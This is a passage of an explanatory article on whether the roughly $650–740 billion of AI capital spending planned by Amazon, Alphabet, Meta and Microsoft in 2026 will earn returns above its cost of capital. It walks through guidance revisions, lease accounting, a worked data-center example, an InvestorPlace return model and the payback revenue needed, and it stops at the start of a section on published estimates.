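# Is Big Tech's 2026 AI spending a bubble or a high-return investment?

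## What did the companies announce, and what is the argument about?

In late January and early February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced or signalled plans to spend about $650 billion that year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Most of the money was for data centers and the chips inside them, chiefly for AI. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers because they run very large data centers, and some counts include a fifth, Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A company's guidance is its public forecast of its own capex.

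Some investors feared the plans would be the worst misallocation of capital since 1999, the height of the internet boom, while others expected unusually high returns. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater argued that the spending had entered an exponential phase that needed outside money. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) quoted Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson, who said that nobody had "invested this much in anything before", but that nobody had had such a promising technology either. Luria added that shareholders were complaining that the companies were investing all their cash and cash flow.

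### What the money buys

A data center is a building full of servers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The servers cost more than the building. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion between October and December 2025. About two-thirds went on GPUs and CPUs, Channel Dive reported, and the rest on longer-lived assets, including large data center sites. GPUs (graphics processing units) do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models, and CPUs are the general-purpose processors found in every computer.

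Alphabet's split is similar, judging by its remarks on the third quarter of 2026, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX*. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet generally expects to use for six years, so this equipment has to earn back its cost in about that time. The other 35% went to data centers, with expected lives of seven to forty years.

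Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft use their computing power themselves and rent it to other businesses through their cloud divisions, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Azure. Alphabet's chief financial officer told analysts that most of its 2026 spending would go to AI computing for Google DeepMind, its AI lab, and for cloud customers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Meta has long used its capacity mainly for its own services and advertising.

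Not all of what is called "AI spending" is for AI. Amazon (2026) listed AI, chips, robotics and low-orbit satellites among the reasons for its spending plan. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said most of the money was for AI, according to GeekWire. By Fitzgerald's count, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accounted for about 73% of the company's capex in the third quarter. If that share held for all of 2026, close to $60 billion of Amazon's capex would be outside the cloud business. Some of what AWS buys is also for ordinary computing rather than AI.

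### The plans for 2026 and their revisions

Fitzgerald's record of the guidance at three dates appears below, next to each company's 2025 spending. For 2025, Amazon reported $131.8 billion of purchases of property and equipment, and Meta (2026) reported capex of $72.2 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet spent $91.4 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. That leaves roughly $115 billion to $120 billion for Microsoft, whose financial year runs from July to June.

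| Billions of dollars | Spent in 2025 | Guidance, early 2026 | Guidance, July 2026 | Guidance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 131.8 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72.2 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 115–120 | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | about 410 | 630–660 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Amazon's number exceeded the roughly $160 billion that Wall Street had expected, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. Meta's range fell short of the roughly $150 billion that analysts had projected, according to TheWrap's *Meta Q4 Earnings Up 11%, Top Wall Street Expectations*.

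Headlines in early February gave totals from $630 billion to more than $700 billion for essentially the same plans, partly because companies gave ranges for their spending. With Microsoft at $140 billion, the low ends add up to $630 billion and the high ends to $660 billion. The $650 billion in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) falls between them. Angelo gave a total of "more than $630 billion" but cited the high ends for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which add up to $520 billion. That leaves only about $110 billion for Microsoft, less than it spent the year before, so Angelo's total was probably too low.

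Oracle accounts for most of the rest. Richter's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex* counts Oracle at $42 billion, Meta at the top of its range and Microsoft at $145 billion to $150 billion. With Amazon and Alphabet included, the total is between $697 billion and $712 billion. Invezz's *Inside Big Tech's $700B AI spend in 2026* also puts the total above $700 billion, with Oracle at $50 billion.

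Differing financial years also make the totals less clear. Oracle's year ends in May, so its annual figure covers different months from Amazon's. Microsoft had given no figure for calendar 2026 when the February totals appeared, so outsiders had to guess. One simple method is to multiply its latest quarter, $37.5 billion, by four to get $150 billion. Every such guess turned out to be far too low.

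The least visible difference between the companies' capex figures is how they count leases. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase on credit and an operating lease much like rent. Microsoft counts the full principal of a finance lease in capex when the lease begins, and Converge Digest noted that the $37.5 billion it reported for the last quarter of 2025 included assets under such leases. Meta counts the principal payments as it makes them. Amazon gives guidance for cash capex, which leaves finance leases out. A building on a fifteen-year finance lease with a principal of $1.5 billion would add $1.5 billion to Microsoft's capex in one quarter, an average of $100 million a year to Meta's, and nothing to Amazon's cash figure. The distortion is small so far. Microsoft's finance leases came to $17.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 3% of what the four companies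 spent.

The "$2 billion a day" figure is annual spending divided by 365. It was too high in February, because $650 billion a year is $1.78 billion a day and $710 billion is $1.95 billion. By October it was exact, because the midpoint of the guidance was $730 billion, or $2.0 billion a day.

The totals grew because three companies raised their plans and Microsoft published a number well above the early estimates. Amazon added $20 billion, and Alphabet raised both ends of its range by $20 billion. Meta (2026) gave a range of $130 billion to $145 billion in July and raised the low end by another $5 billion in October. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports the same October figures as Fitzgerald.

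Actual spending has kept pace. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months, by Fitzgerald's count. Subtracting that from their full-year guidance leaves roughly $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter. The remainder is probably somewhat larger, because Fitzgerald appears to include finance leases in Amazon's spending, while Amazon's guidance excludes them.

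### Why Microsoft has three different figures

Microsoft lowered its spending guidance for calendar 2026 from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. Judging by its own explanations, it did not make these cuts because it had lost confidence.

In April, Microsoft (2026) gave its first calendar-year capex figure, roughly $190 billion, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. Some of the growth in capex since 2025 therefore comes from higher hardware prices rather than additional computing capacity.

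In July Microsoft (2026) raised the assumed useful life of its data centers and offices, meaning the number of years it expects to use them, from 15 to 25. This affects how it classifies leases. Under US accounting rules, a lease generally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, and many companies set the threshold at 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore be operating leases, which it leaves out of capex. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said the investment plan was otherwise unchanged, so the $15 billion drop came from the accounting change.

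The October figure dropped because some computing capacity that Microsoft had expected from outside suppliers was late, and Hood moved those deliveries into the first half of 2027 (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Herrera (2026) also reported the delays in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, along with Hood's remark that demand still exceeded supply. Under the lease accounting used in April, the October figure would be about $185 billion, and the total for the four companies would be about $735 billion to $755 billion.

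### What the companies have said about 2027

None of the four had published a dollar figure for 2027 by the end of October, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, Alphabet expected a significant increase, and Microsoft expected its spending to accelerate between January and June. In July, analysts' estimates of the four companies' combined 2027 spending averaged nearly $950 billion, according to *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026). Fitzgerald thought $1 trillion was likely.

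Guidance is a forecast that a company can change. When an analyst asked in July what would happen if the industry overbuilt, Hood answered that most of Microsoft's money goes on processors with relatively short lead times, so the company would order fewer if demand weakened. It could also delay or stagger construction. That is a fair point about money not yet spent, but it doesn't apply to chips already installed, and long contracts limit a company's freedom to stop spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations.

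### The arithmetic of one data center

Judging whether such spending pays off requires a few accounting ideas, which are easier to see in a small example with invented numbers. Suppose a company builds a data center for $100 million. The servers cost $60 million and last six years, and the building and its power equipment cost $40 million and last twenty.

The company pays the $100 million at the start but spreads the cost in its accounts over the useful lives of the assets. The yearly charge, called depreciation, is $10 million for the servers and $2 million for the building, or $12 million in total. Running the center (electricity, staff, repairs) costs another $8 million a year, and the company pays 20% of its profit in tax. The table shows two cases that differ only in how much customers pay.

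| Millions of dollars a year | Weak revenue | Strong revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 25 | 35 |
| Running costs | 8 | 8 |
| Depreciation | 12 | 12 |
| Operating profit | 5 | 15 |
| Tax | 1 | 3 |
| Operating profit after tax | 4 | 12 |
| Return on the $100 million invested | 4% | 12% |
| Cash from operations | 16 | 24 |

Return on invested capital (ROIC) is yearly operating profit after tax divided by the capital put into the business. The benchmark for ROIC is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for the use of their money. The data center reports a profit in both cases, but if the cost of capital is 9%, it destroys value when revenue is weak, because its owners could have earned 9% elsewhere at similar risk. Misallocation here means investment that earns less than its cost of capital.

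Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex, and it can differ widely from profit. In the strong case, it is minus $100 million at the outset and plus $24 million in each of the next six years, until the servers need replacing. If the company builds a second center a year later for $150 million, its free cash flow that year is $24 million minus $150 million, or minus $126 million, even though the first center is doing very well. A company that keeps building faster can report healthy profits and negative free cash flow for years, and it has to cover the shortfall with savings or outside money. Amazon was already close to negative free cash flow in 2025, when it had $11.2 billion of free cash flow and $77.7 billion of net income.

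One good year proves little, because many analysts divide profit by the investment's value after depreciation, which shrinks each year. By the start of the sixth year, the accounts would value the data center at only $40 million, so the weak case's $4 million of profit would look like a 10% return, well above the cost of capital. But over the full six years, the investment would earn about 5.6% a year, assuming the building is sold at its remaining accounting value of $28 million. During a fast build-out, this measure can also understate the return, because the company has paid for centers that have no customers yet.

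The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the servers last six years. If they wore out or became obsolete after three, depreciation would be $20 million a year, and operating profit in the strong case would fall from $15 million to $5 million.

### Three questions that the debate mixes

People who argue about an "AI bubble" may be arguing about whether AI is useful, whether these companies will earn more than their cost of capital, or whether their shares are overpriced. The answers to these questions can differ, as the small data center shows.

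Suppose the center's customers save $60 million a year by using it. If the center has few rivals, its owner can charge $35 million and earn 12%. If several competitors build similar centers and the price falls to $25 million, the owner earns 4%. AI is equally useful in both cases, but competition shifts more of the benefit from the owner to the customers.

An investor's return also depends on the price paid for the shares. At a 9% cost of capital, the center's future cash is worth about $124 million today in the strong case and about $88 million in the weak one. An investor who pays $200 million for the strong center loses money even though the business is good, because it will return only $172 million in total over the six years, including the sale of the building. An investor who pays $70 million for the weak center earns about 16% a year, even though the company that built it for $100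 million wasted money. In a bubble, asset prices are higher than plausible future cash flows justify, and they stay high because buyers hope to resell at a higher price. Misallocation by the companies is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a bubble.

In July 2026, Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had grown 82%, far more than analysts expected, and raised its capex guidance to as much as $205 billion. Its shares then fell more than 7% in a day, as Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported. The growth is good evidence that customers want the product, and the fall shows that investors had become warier of the cost, but neither number measures the return on the investment.

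Jassy said in February that Amazon was earning money from AI capacity as fast as it could install it, and Hood has said quarter after quarter that demand exceeds supply. Both statements are strong evidence that the capacity is useful but only partial evidence about returns, because a data center that is full at today's prices may have to charge less in its fourth or fifth year. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Hood in April that investors were nervous about capex growing so much faster than revenue. Hood replied that equipment takes time to start earning, that about a third of the money goes into fifteen-year assets, and that Microsoft had over $600 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. That answers the worry about timing. Amazon went further and promised "strong long-term return on invested capital", which is the right measure, but it gave no percentage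 or date.

Commentators also differ over whose gains they count. Richter welcomed the plans because they would put cash worth about 2.1% of US GDP into the economy, but expected shareholders to dislike them. In Invezz's account of the February dispute, sceptics warned that the industry might build years ahead of demand, and supporters replied that AI was transforming the whole economy. They could both turn out to be right, because AI could be useful across the economy even if the companies earn poor returns on their spending.

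## How do supporters calculate a high return?

The choice between "misallocation" and "generational ROIC" comes from InvestorPlace's February 2026 article *The AI Capex Debate*. InvestorPlace publishes investment newsletters, and the article ends by promoting a way to buy into an AI company for less than $10 before its stock market debut. InvestorPlace therefore had a commercial reason to be optimistic, but the article shows most of its calculations, so readers can check them.

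InvestorPlace concluded that five hyperscalers spending about $700 billion a year for 20 years would eventually earn roughly 28% a year on their capital. For comparison, it put Google's return on invested capital at 25% to 30% and Microsoft's at 35% to 40%.

### From wages to revenue

Supporters start with what the AI industry might sell once it is mature. The smallest market is consumer subscriptions. InvestorPlace counted 3.5 billion people who could afford one and assumed that half would subscribe in the United States and other rich countries, a fifth in Europe and South America, and 5% in poorer countries. That gives 625 million subscribers, who would pay $120 billion a year at an average of $16 a month.

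The next market is knowledge work, meaning the work of lawyers, engineers, accountants and other office professionals. About 560 million people do such work for an average of $58,000 a year, which comes to $32 trillion. InvestorPlace assumed that AI would automate 40% of it and that sellers of AI would collect 20% of the value as revenue:

$32 trillion × 40% × 20% = $2.56 trillion a year

This is far more than companies now spend on software. InvestorPlace argues that a customer who saves $100 in wages will compare the price of AI with those wages rather than with its software budget. Its estimates range from about $1 trillion in the cautious case to about $5 trillion in the optimistic one.

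The largest market is robotics. About 3 billion people do physical work for an average of $13,000 a year, or $39 trillion in total. InvestorPlace expected robot leasing to bring in $4 trillion to $5 trillion a year, and it rounded the total for all three markets to $7 trillion.

### From revenue to a 28% return

InvestorPlace expected operating margins (operating profit as a share of revenue) of 50% to 60% on consumer subscriptions, 35% to 45% on knowledge work and 20% to 30% on robots. It put the blended margin at 32%, which is consistent with the roughly 31% given by the midpoints of its ranges.

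The estimate of new capital starts with $700 billion a year for 20 years, or $14 trillion, and subtracts 55% to 60% for replacing worn-out or obsolete equipment.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Consumer, knowledge work and robotics | $7 trillion |
| Operating profit | 32% of revenue | $2.24 trillion |
| Profit after tax | Less 21% tax | $1.77 trillion |
| New capital | $14 trillion less about $8.1 trillion of replacements | $5.9 trillion |
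| Total capital | Plus $0.5 trillion already in place | $6.4 trillion |
| ROIC | $1.77 trillion ÷ $6.4 trillion | 28% |

InvestorPlace's bull case has revenue of $10 trillion and a 40% margin, which gives an ROIC of about 49%. Its bear case gives about 8%. InvestorPlace did not publish all the inputs for the bear case, but revenue of $3.2 trillion, a 20% margin and a 23% tax rate would produce that figure. It called the bull case the more likely of the two by far, without explaining why. It described the bear-case return as barely above the cost of capital, but elsewhere in the article it put the cost of capital at 12%, which would mean that an 8% return destroys value.

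### Checking the steps

Consumer subscriptions hardly matter. Without them, the final return would be about half a percentage point lower.

The calculated return depends heavily on the 20% share of knowledge work. InvestorPlace based that share on the history of business software, but sellers can only keep it if competition doesn't push prices down. At 10%, revenue would fall by $1.28 trillion and ROIC to 23%.

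The robotics estimate is inconsistent with the one for knowledge work. If robots replace the same 40% of work and sellers collect the same 20% of its value, $39 trillion of wages gives $3.1 trillion, not $4 trillion to $5 trillion. Reaching that range would require sellers to collect 26% to 32% of the value. A higher share is defensible because the customer is leasing a machine as well as software, but the calculation must then include the cost of the machines. If each robot does the work of three people, replacing 40% of 3 billion workers would take 400 million robots. At $15,000 each, the bottom of the range that InvestorPlace thought robots must reach, they would cost $6 trillion. That would nearly double the capital in the calculation and cut ROIC to about 14%.

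The robots are one example of a broader mismatch between the revenue and the capital. The $7 trillion is the revenue of the whole AI industry, including AI labs, software companies and robot makers, while the $6.4 trillion is the capital of five hyperscalers. When a law firm pays for an AI assistant, a hyperscaler may receive only what the assistant's developer spends on computing. The hyperscalers would need to keep about 43% of the industry's profit to earn 12% on their capital in year 20, and InvestorPlace in effect assumed they would keep all of it.

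Replacement spending, which averages about $405 billion a year, is easier to correct for. Leaving it out of capital is legitimate only if it is subtracted from profit, as depreciation would be. InvestorPlace did not say whether its margins already included this cost. If they did not, subtracting it lowers ROIC to 23%.

InvestorPlace's figure of $5.9 trillion in new capital is reasonable. If the companies divide their spending like the small data center described earlier, 60% would go to servers that last six years and 40% to buildings that last 20. After 20 years, the servers and buildings still in use would have cost $8.1 trillion and would be worth $4.1 trillion after depreciation. The $5.9 trillion figure lies between those two amounts.

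The assumed capex of $700 billion a year for 20 years already looks too low, because Fitzgerald thought four of the five companies would probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027. At $1 trillion a year, with no extra revenue, ROIC would be 20%.

| Change to the calculation | ROIC in year 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Robotics revenue of $3.1 trillion | 23% |
| Replacement spending charged separately | 23% |
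| Capex of $1 trillion a year | 20% |
| All three changes above | 11% |
| Hyperscalers keep half the profit, no other change | 14% |

The 11% is probably too low, because companies that spent $1 trillion a year would expect to sell more. Two of InvestorPlace's other assumptions were cautious. It used today's wages for a date 20 years away, although total pay would be 80% higher by then if it grew by 3% a year. It also treated all the capex as spending on AI, although some of Amazon's pays for warehouses and satellites. The 28% could therefore be too low or too high. The result depends mostly on the automation rate and the sellers' share, and nobody has good evidence for either figure 20 years ahead.

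### What the early losses do to the return

Even if every assumption is right, a 28% return in year 20 doesn't mean the whole plan earns 28%, because the companies spend the money long before most of the profit arrives. InvestorPlace acknowledged that returns would follow a J-curve, getting worse before they improve, and estimated that ROIC would pass 12% only around year nine or ten.

With that estimate, we can roughly calculate the plan's present value. At a discount rate of 12%, a dollar due in one year is worth 89 cents today, and a dollar due in 20 years is worth about 10 cents. A plan breaks even when the present value of its returns equals the present value of its costs.

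The calculation starts with $500 billion of capital and adds $295 billion a year, which is $5.9 trillion spread evenly over 20 years. By year ten, capital is $3.45 trillion, and a 12% return on it gives a profit of $414 billion. Profit then has to grow by 15.6% a year to reach $1.77 trillion in year 20. Applying the same growth rate to the first ten years gives a profit of $112 billion in year one. If depreciation covers replacements, the cash left for investors each year is profit minus the $295 billion of new investment.

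| Year | Capital ($ billion) | Profit after tax ($ billion) | ROIC | Cash left over ($ billion) | Value today at 12% ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 795 | 112 | 14% | −183 | −163 |
| 5 | 1,975 | 200 | 10% | −95 | −54 |
| 10 | 3,450 | 414 | 12% | 119 | 38 |
| 15 | 4,925 | 856 | 17% | 561 | 102 |
| 20 | 6,400 | 1,770 | 28% | 1,475 | 153 |

The profits over all 20 years have a present value of $2.76 trillion. The new investment costs $2.20 trillion in present value, and the starting capital adds $0.50 trillion, for a total of $2.70 trillion. Relative to that total, the plan roughly breaks even, with a gain of about $50 billion, or about $170 billion if ROIC passes 12% in year nine.

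Assuming steady growth overstates profit in the first few years, when InvestorPlace expected returns to look terrible. If profit instead rose in a straight line from zero to $414 billion in year ten, the plan would fall about $35 billion short, still close to break-even. The discount rate matters more. At 9%, the plan would be $600 billion to $800 billion ahead.

These figures exclude profits after year 20. If profit stayed at $1.77 trillion a year forever, those later years would add about $1.5 trillion of value today, and the plan would earn about 17% a year. That would be an excellent investment, although well short of 28%. If the profits lasted only five more years, they would add less than $0.7 trillion. At a 12% cost of capital, almost all the value InvestorPlace's plan creates therefore comes from profits after about 2045.

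The plan also runs short of cash in each of its first seven years, by about $800 billion in total. InvestorPlace thought the hyperscalers could cover such losses "essentially indefinitely" from their other businesses. Amazon's free cash flow had turned negative by the autumn, with an outflow of $42.4 billion over 12 months, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

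### Jensen Huang on computing power and revenue

Company leaders base their case on current demand rather than on wages 20 years ahead. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. On the company's February 2026 earnings call, he said he was confident his customers' cash flow would grow because "compute is revenues", Fortune (2026) reported. AI models read and write in units called tokens, which customers pay for. Producing tokens requires computing power, so a company without enough of it loses revenue.

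Huang also argued that $700 billion a year was too little. He said the world used to invest $300 billion to $400 billion a year in ordinary computing, and that AI needs a thousand times as much computation. Oreskovic (2026) wrote in *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year on AI* that people might one day remember the call as the peak of the AI bubble. Oreskovic calculated that the five largest customers would be spending $5.6 trillion in 2029 if they doubled their capex every year.

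On the same call, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said Meta had improved the AI model behind its advertising and clicks on Facebook ads had risen by 3.5%, according to AllMind's *Q4 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. A small improvement across a very large advertising business can pay for a lot of chips, and the revenue doesn't depend on whether an AI lab can pay its bills.

A company short of computing power loses sales, as Huang says, but its return also depends on how much revenue each dollar of equipment brings in. The small data center described earlier had revenue in both cases and still destroyed value in one. A thousandfold rise in computation also does not bring a proportional rise in revenue, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Kress said that Nvidia's newest systems had cut the cost of a token to as little as one thirty-fifth of its cost on the older Hopper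 chips. Cheaper tokens benefit customers, but they also let a company with new chips undercut one that is still paying for old ones.

Huang has an interest in the answer, since five large customers provided a little over half of Nvidia's data center revenue. His forecast about their cash flow has been half right so far. Amazon's cash from operations rose by a third in the year to June, according to Tunguz, a technology investor. But Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by 70% in the year to September, to $62 billion, because capex grew faster than cash from operations.

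### Andy Jassy on the return at AWS

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has explained in more detail how Amazon expects to earn back the money. In February, he told analysts that Amazon was not chasing sales without regard to profit, CRN reported. In his 2026 letter to shareholders, he blamed the weak cash flow on rapid growth, because AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. Jassy wrote that AWS had gone through the same cycle during its first big wave of growth, and that Amazon had liked the results.

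He also wrote that Amazon was not spending $200 billion "on a hunch", because customers had already committed to pay for a substantial portion of the AWS capacity it was funding in 2026. One commitment, from OpenAI, was worth more than $100 billion.

On the July earnings call, Jassy said that servers and networking equipment take a little less than three years on average to break even and last at least five or six, according to VectorShift's transcript. He also said that customers were signing up for most of the AI capacity for at least five years at fixed prices. This partly addresses the concern that prices at a full data center may have to fall in its fourth or fifth year, because the contracts cover most of the servers' life, provided that the customers can keep paying.

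If the $60 million of servers in the small data center break even in three years, they generate about $20 million of cash a year. Over five years, that is a return of about 20% a year before tax, and over six, about 24%. Jassy did not say whether the $20 million also has to pay for the building. If it does, the owner has spent $100 million rather than $60 million, and the return falls to about 8% over five years or 11% over six, counting the building at its remaining value in the accounts. A payback slightly shorter than three years would raise all four figures a little. Jassy's numbers are therefore consistent with either a very good investment or a mediocre one, depending on whether the cash has to cover the building, which Amazon has not disclosed.

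AWS's overall profitability supports the case for a high return. Xinhua reported that its third-quarter operating income was $17.8 billion on revenue of $46.0 billion, a margin of 38.6%. That is higher than InvestorPlace's 32% for the whole industry and within the site's range for knowledge work. But most of AWS's revenue still comes from ordinary cloud computing. In July, AI accounted for just over $25 billion of its $169 billion run-rate revenue (a recent quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year). *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy said in October that AI margins were "rapidly improving" and well ahead of where ordinary cloud margins had been at a similar stage. That suggests AI is still less profitable than the rest of AWS.

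Jassy gave two reasons to expect AI margins to keep rising. First, Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, which he predicted in his letter would eventually save tens of billions of dollars of capex a year. Second, AWS owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods. He told analysts that a cloud company that rents from specialist AI data center firms has an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower.

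A company's overall ROIC averages the returns on old and new capital, so a high figure is weak evidence about its latest investments. Capobianco (2026) noted in *The Economics Of Large Tech Investment* that Big Tech's ROIC was still high in February, but warned that owning more equipment would make profits more sensitive to prices and to how fully the companies use their capacity. A better test is to compare profit growth with recent spending. AWS's operating income in the third quarter was $6.3 billion higher than a year earlier. Over a full year, after 21% tax, that would be about $20 billion, or 15% of the $131.8 billion that Amazon spent on property and equipment in 2025. This estimate is rough, because including spending on warehouses makes it too low, while including profit from equipment bought in 2026 and from ordinary cloud customers makes it too high. Still, 15% is above InvestorPlace's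 12% hurdle, which is some evidence in Jassy's favor.

In the longer term, Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion of yearly revenue in five to ten years. Bishop (2026) points out in *Andy Jassy's prediction* that no business has ever reached that level. From the $184 billion run rate that Amazon (2026) reported for the third quarter, AWS would have to grow by 40% a year to get there in five years, or by 18% a year to get there in ten. If the forecast is right, the spending would pay off comfortably. At AWS's current margin and a 21% tax rate, $1 trillion of revenue would bring in about $305 billion of after-tax profit. That is a 12% return on $2.5 trillion of capital, which is more than eleven times Amazon's entire capex plan for 2026.

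Much of that growth has to come from customers who have hardly started using AI. Jassy describes demand as a barbell. At one end, AI labs use enormous amounts of computing power, and at the other, companies use AI to cut costs in areas such as customer service. The middle is the everyday software businesses already run, most of which makes little use of AI. He expects the middle to become the largest part but, as Tunguz noted, admitted he did not know whether it would grow as fast as the labs' demand has. In an October interview, he also said that running AI models was still about ten times too expensive for this purpose, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026). If prices fall to a tenth of their present level, revenue from that work will grow only if customers buy more than ten times as much.

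### Spending as an option on more capable AI

InvestorPlace's 28% figure assumes that AI improves gradually. Separately, InvestorPlace argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task at least as well as people, could make the market far larger, and that companies that already own data centers would be best placed to serve it. On this view, the hyperscalers are buying an option, which is a chance to profit if AGI arrives.

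An investment that will probably lose money can still be worth making if the less likely outcome is valuable enough. Suppose a plan costs $100 and would be worth $80 if AI improves gradually, which is the more likely case, or $300 if AGI arrives. The plan's expected value exceeds its cost if the chance of AGI is above about 9%.

But InvestorPlace gave neither a probability nor a believable payoff. It wrote that AGI would make its $7 trillion figure look too small by one zero, "possibly two". By its own figures, the world's knowledge workers and physical workers together earn $71 trillion a year. With one extra zero, AI sellers would collect nearly as much as all those workers earn, and with two, about ten times as much. InvestorPlace also expected AGI to cost a fraction of a cent per query. If several companies sold it that cheaply, most of the benefit would go to their customers. Without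 a probability and a believable payoff, the same argument could justify $7 trillion of capex a year as easily as $700 billion.

The argument also has a timing problem. InvestorPlace called AGI plausible within five to ten years, but servers last about five or six years, so many bought in 2026 would be gone or outdated by then. The buildings and power connections would still be there. If AGI comes within two or three years, the servers would also contribute to the return, making the argument much stronger.

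An ordinary stock option also costs much less than the stock, and the buyer can lose no more than the option's price. A hyperscaler that builds and equips a data center pays the full cost in advance. If it puts up the building first and waits to order the servers, it has something closer to a real option. In the small example, that puts $40 million at risk instead of $100 million. Jassy claims Amazon has this flexibility, and the company usually buys servers only a few months before it needs them. "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital," he said in July. Microsoft makes a similar case for its short-lived equipment. Tunguz considered Microsoft the more cautious of the two because it spent $35.8 billion in cash on capex in the second quarter, compared with Amazon's $53.1 billion.

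Long-term contracts, such as Alphabet's purchase commitments, reduce companies' freedom to wait and see how AI develops. Jassy said in October that Amazon had planned its capex for the next eight to ten quarters and could see demand from its largest capacity deals into 2029. The customer contracts that make Amazon's revenue more predictable also oblige it to supply the computing power.

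## How much would AI have to earn to cover the cost?

Sceptics usually start with what the data centers cost, work out how much revenue would pay for them, and compare that with what AI earns now or might earn soon. The largest input is money the companies are already spending, whereas the supporters' 28% return depends on guesses about the world's workers 20 years from now. Sceptics still have to estimate how long the equipment will last, what it will cost to run and what return its owners require.

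### The payback condition

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, give a simplified condition that a hyperscaler's AI revenue has to meet each year:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ L + running costs + r × K

The first term is depreciation, where L is the useful life of the equipment in years. Running costs include power, cooling, networking, labor and maintenance. The last term is the required return, where K is the capital invested and r is the cost of capital. With a 9% cost of capital, the small data center described earlier would need to earn $29 million in its first year: $12 million for depreciation, $8 million for running costs and $9 million for the required return. That is between its revenue of $25 million in the weak case and $35 million in the strong case.

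Now suppose the hyperscalers spend $700 billion once, on equipment that lasts five years, and their cost of capital is 10%. Depreciation is $140 billion a year. The required return is $70 billion in the first year, so they need $210 billion of revenue that year, plus enough to cover running costs. The required return shrinks as the equipment loses value, and in the fifth year they need $154 billion plus running costs.

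If they spend $700 billion every year, by the fifth year they own five sets of equipment, each depreciating by $140 billion a year, so annual depreciation totals $700 billion. The formula fits a single purchase, so capex here must mean the original cost of all equipment still in use, $3.5 trillion. The capital invested falls from $2.1 trillion just after each year's purchase to $1.4 trillion just before the next, averaging $1.75 trillion. A 10% return on that average is $175 billion, which brings the total to $875 billion a year before running costs.

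Running costs are harder to estimate. In the small data center, they were 8% of the construction cost each year. At that rate, they would add $56 billion a year for one year's purchases and $280 billion a year for five years' worth.

Buildings and power equipment last much longer than five years, which lowers the amount AI would have to earn. The table also shows the result if 40% of the money is spent on buildings that last 20 years.

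| Billions of dollars a year | $700 billion once, all lasting five years | $700 billion once, with 20-year buildings | $700 billion every year, all lasting five years | $700 billion every year, with 20-year buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 140 | 98 | 700 | 490 |
| Cost of capital | 70 | 70 | 175 | 228 |
| Needed before running costs | 210 | 168 | 875 | 718 |
| Running costs | 56 | 56 | 280 | 280 |
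| Revenue needed | 266 | 224 | 1,155 | 998 |

The first two columns of figures are for the first year and the last two for the fifth. If the companies kept spending 40% on buildings, the saving would disappear after ten years because they would have so many buildings to pay for. But by then they would have more buildings than their servers could fill, so they could build fewer. Corporate tax would raise the amount AI has to earn. If shareholders want a 10% return after 21% corporate tax, the $175 billion becomes about $222 billion.

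A reasonable estimate, therefore, is that the data centers would have to bring in about $1 trillion a year after five years of spending at the February 2026 level. Customers would have to pay more than that for AI, because the data centers' owners receive only part of the money.

To cover the cost, the owners also need revenue from a single $700 billion purchase to fall by no more than about a fifth between the first year and the fifth. Prices for a given level of AI are falling much faster than that, so each server has to produce more tokens as it ages. Software can help. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending short and long requests to separate groups of machines roughly halved the number of GPUs needed for one peak hour of regional traffic at Microsoft. A gain of that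 size offsets one halving of the price, so owners will need further gains if prices keep falling.

### The published estimates

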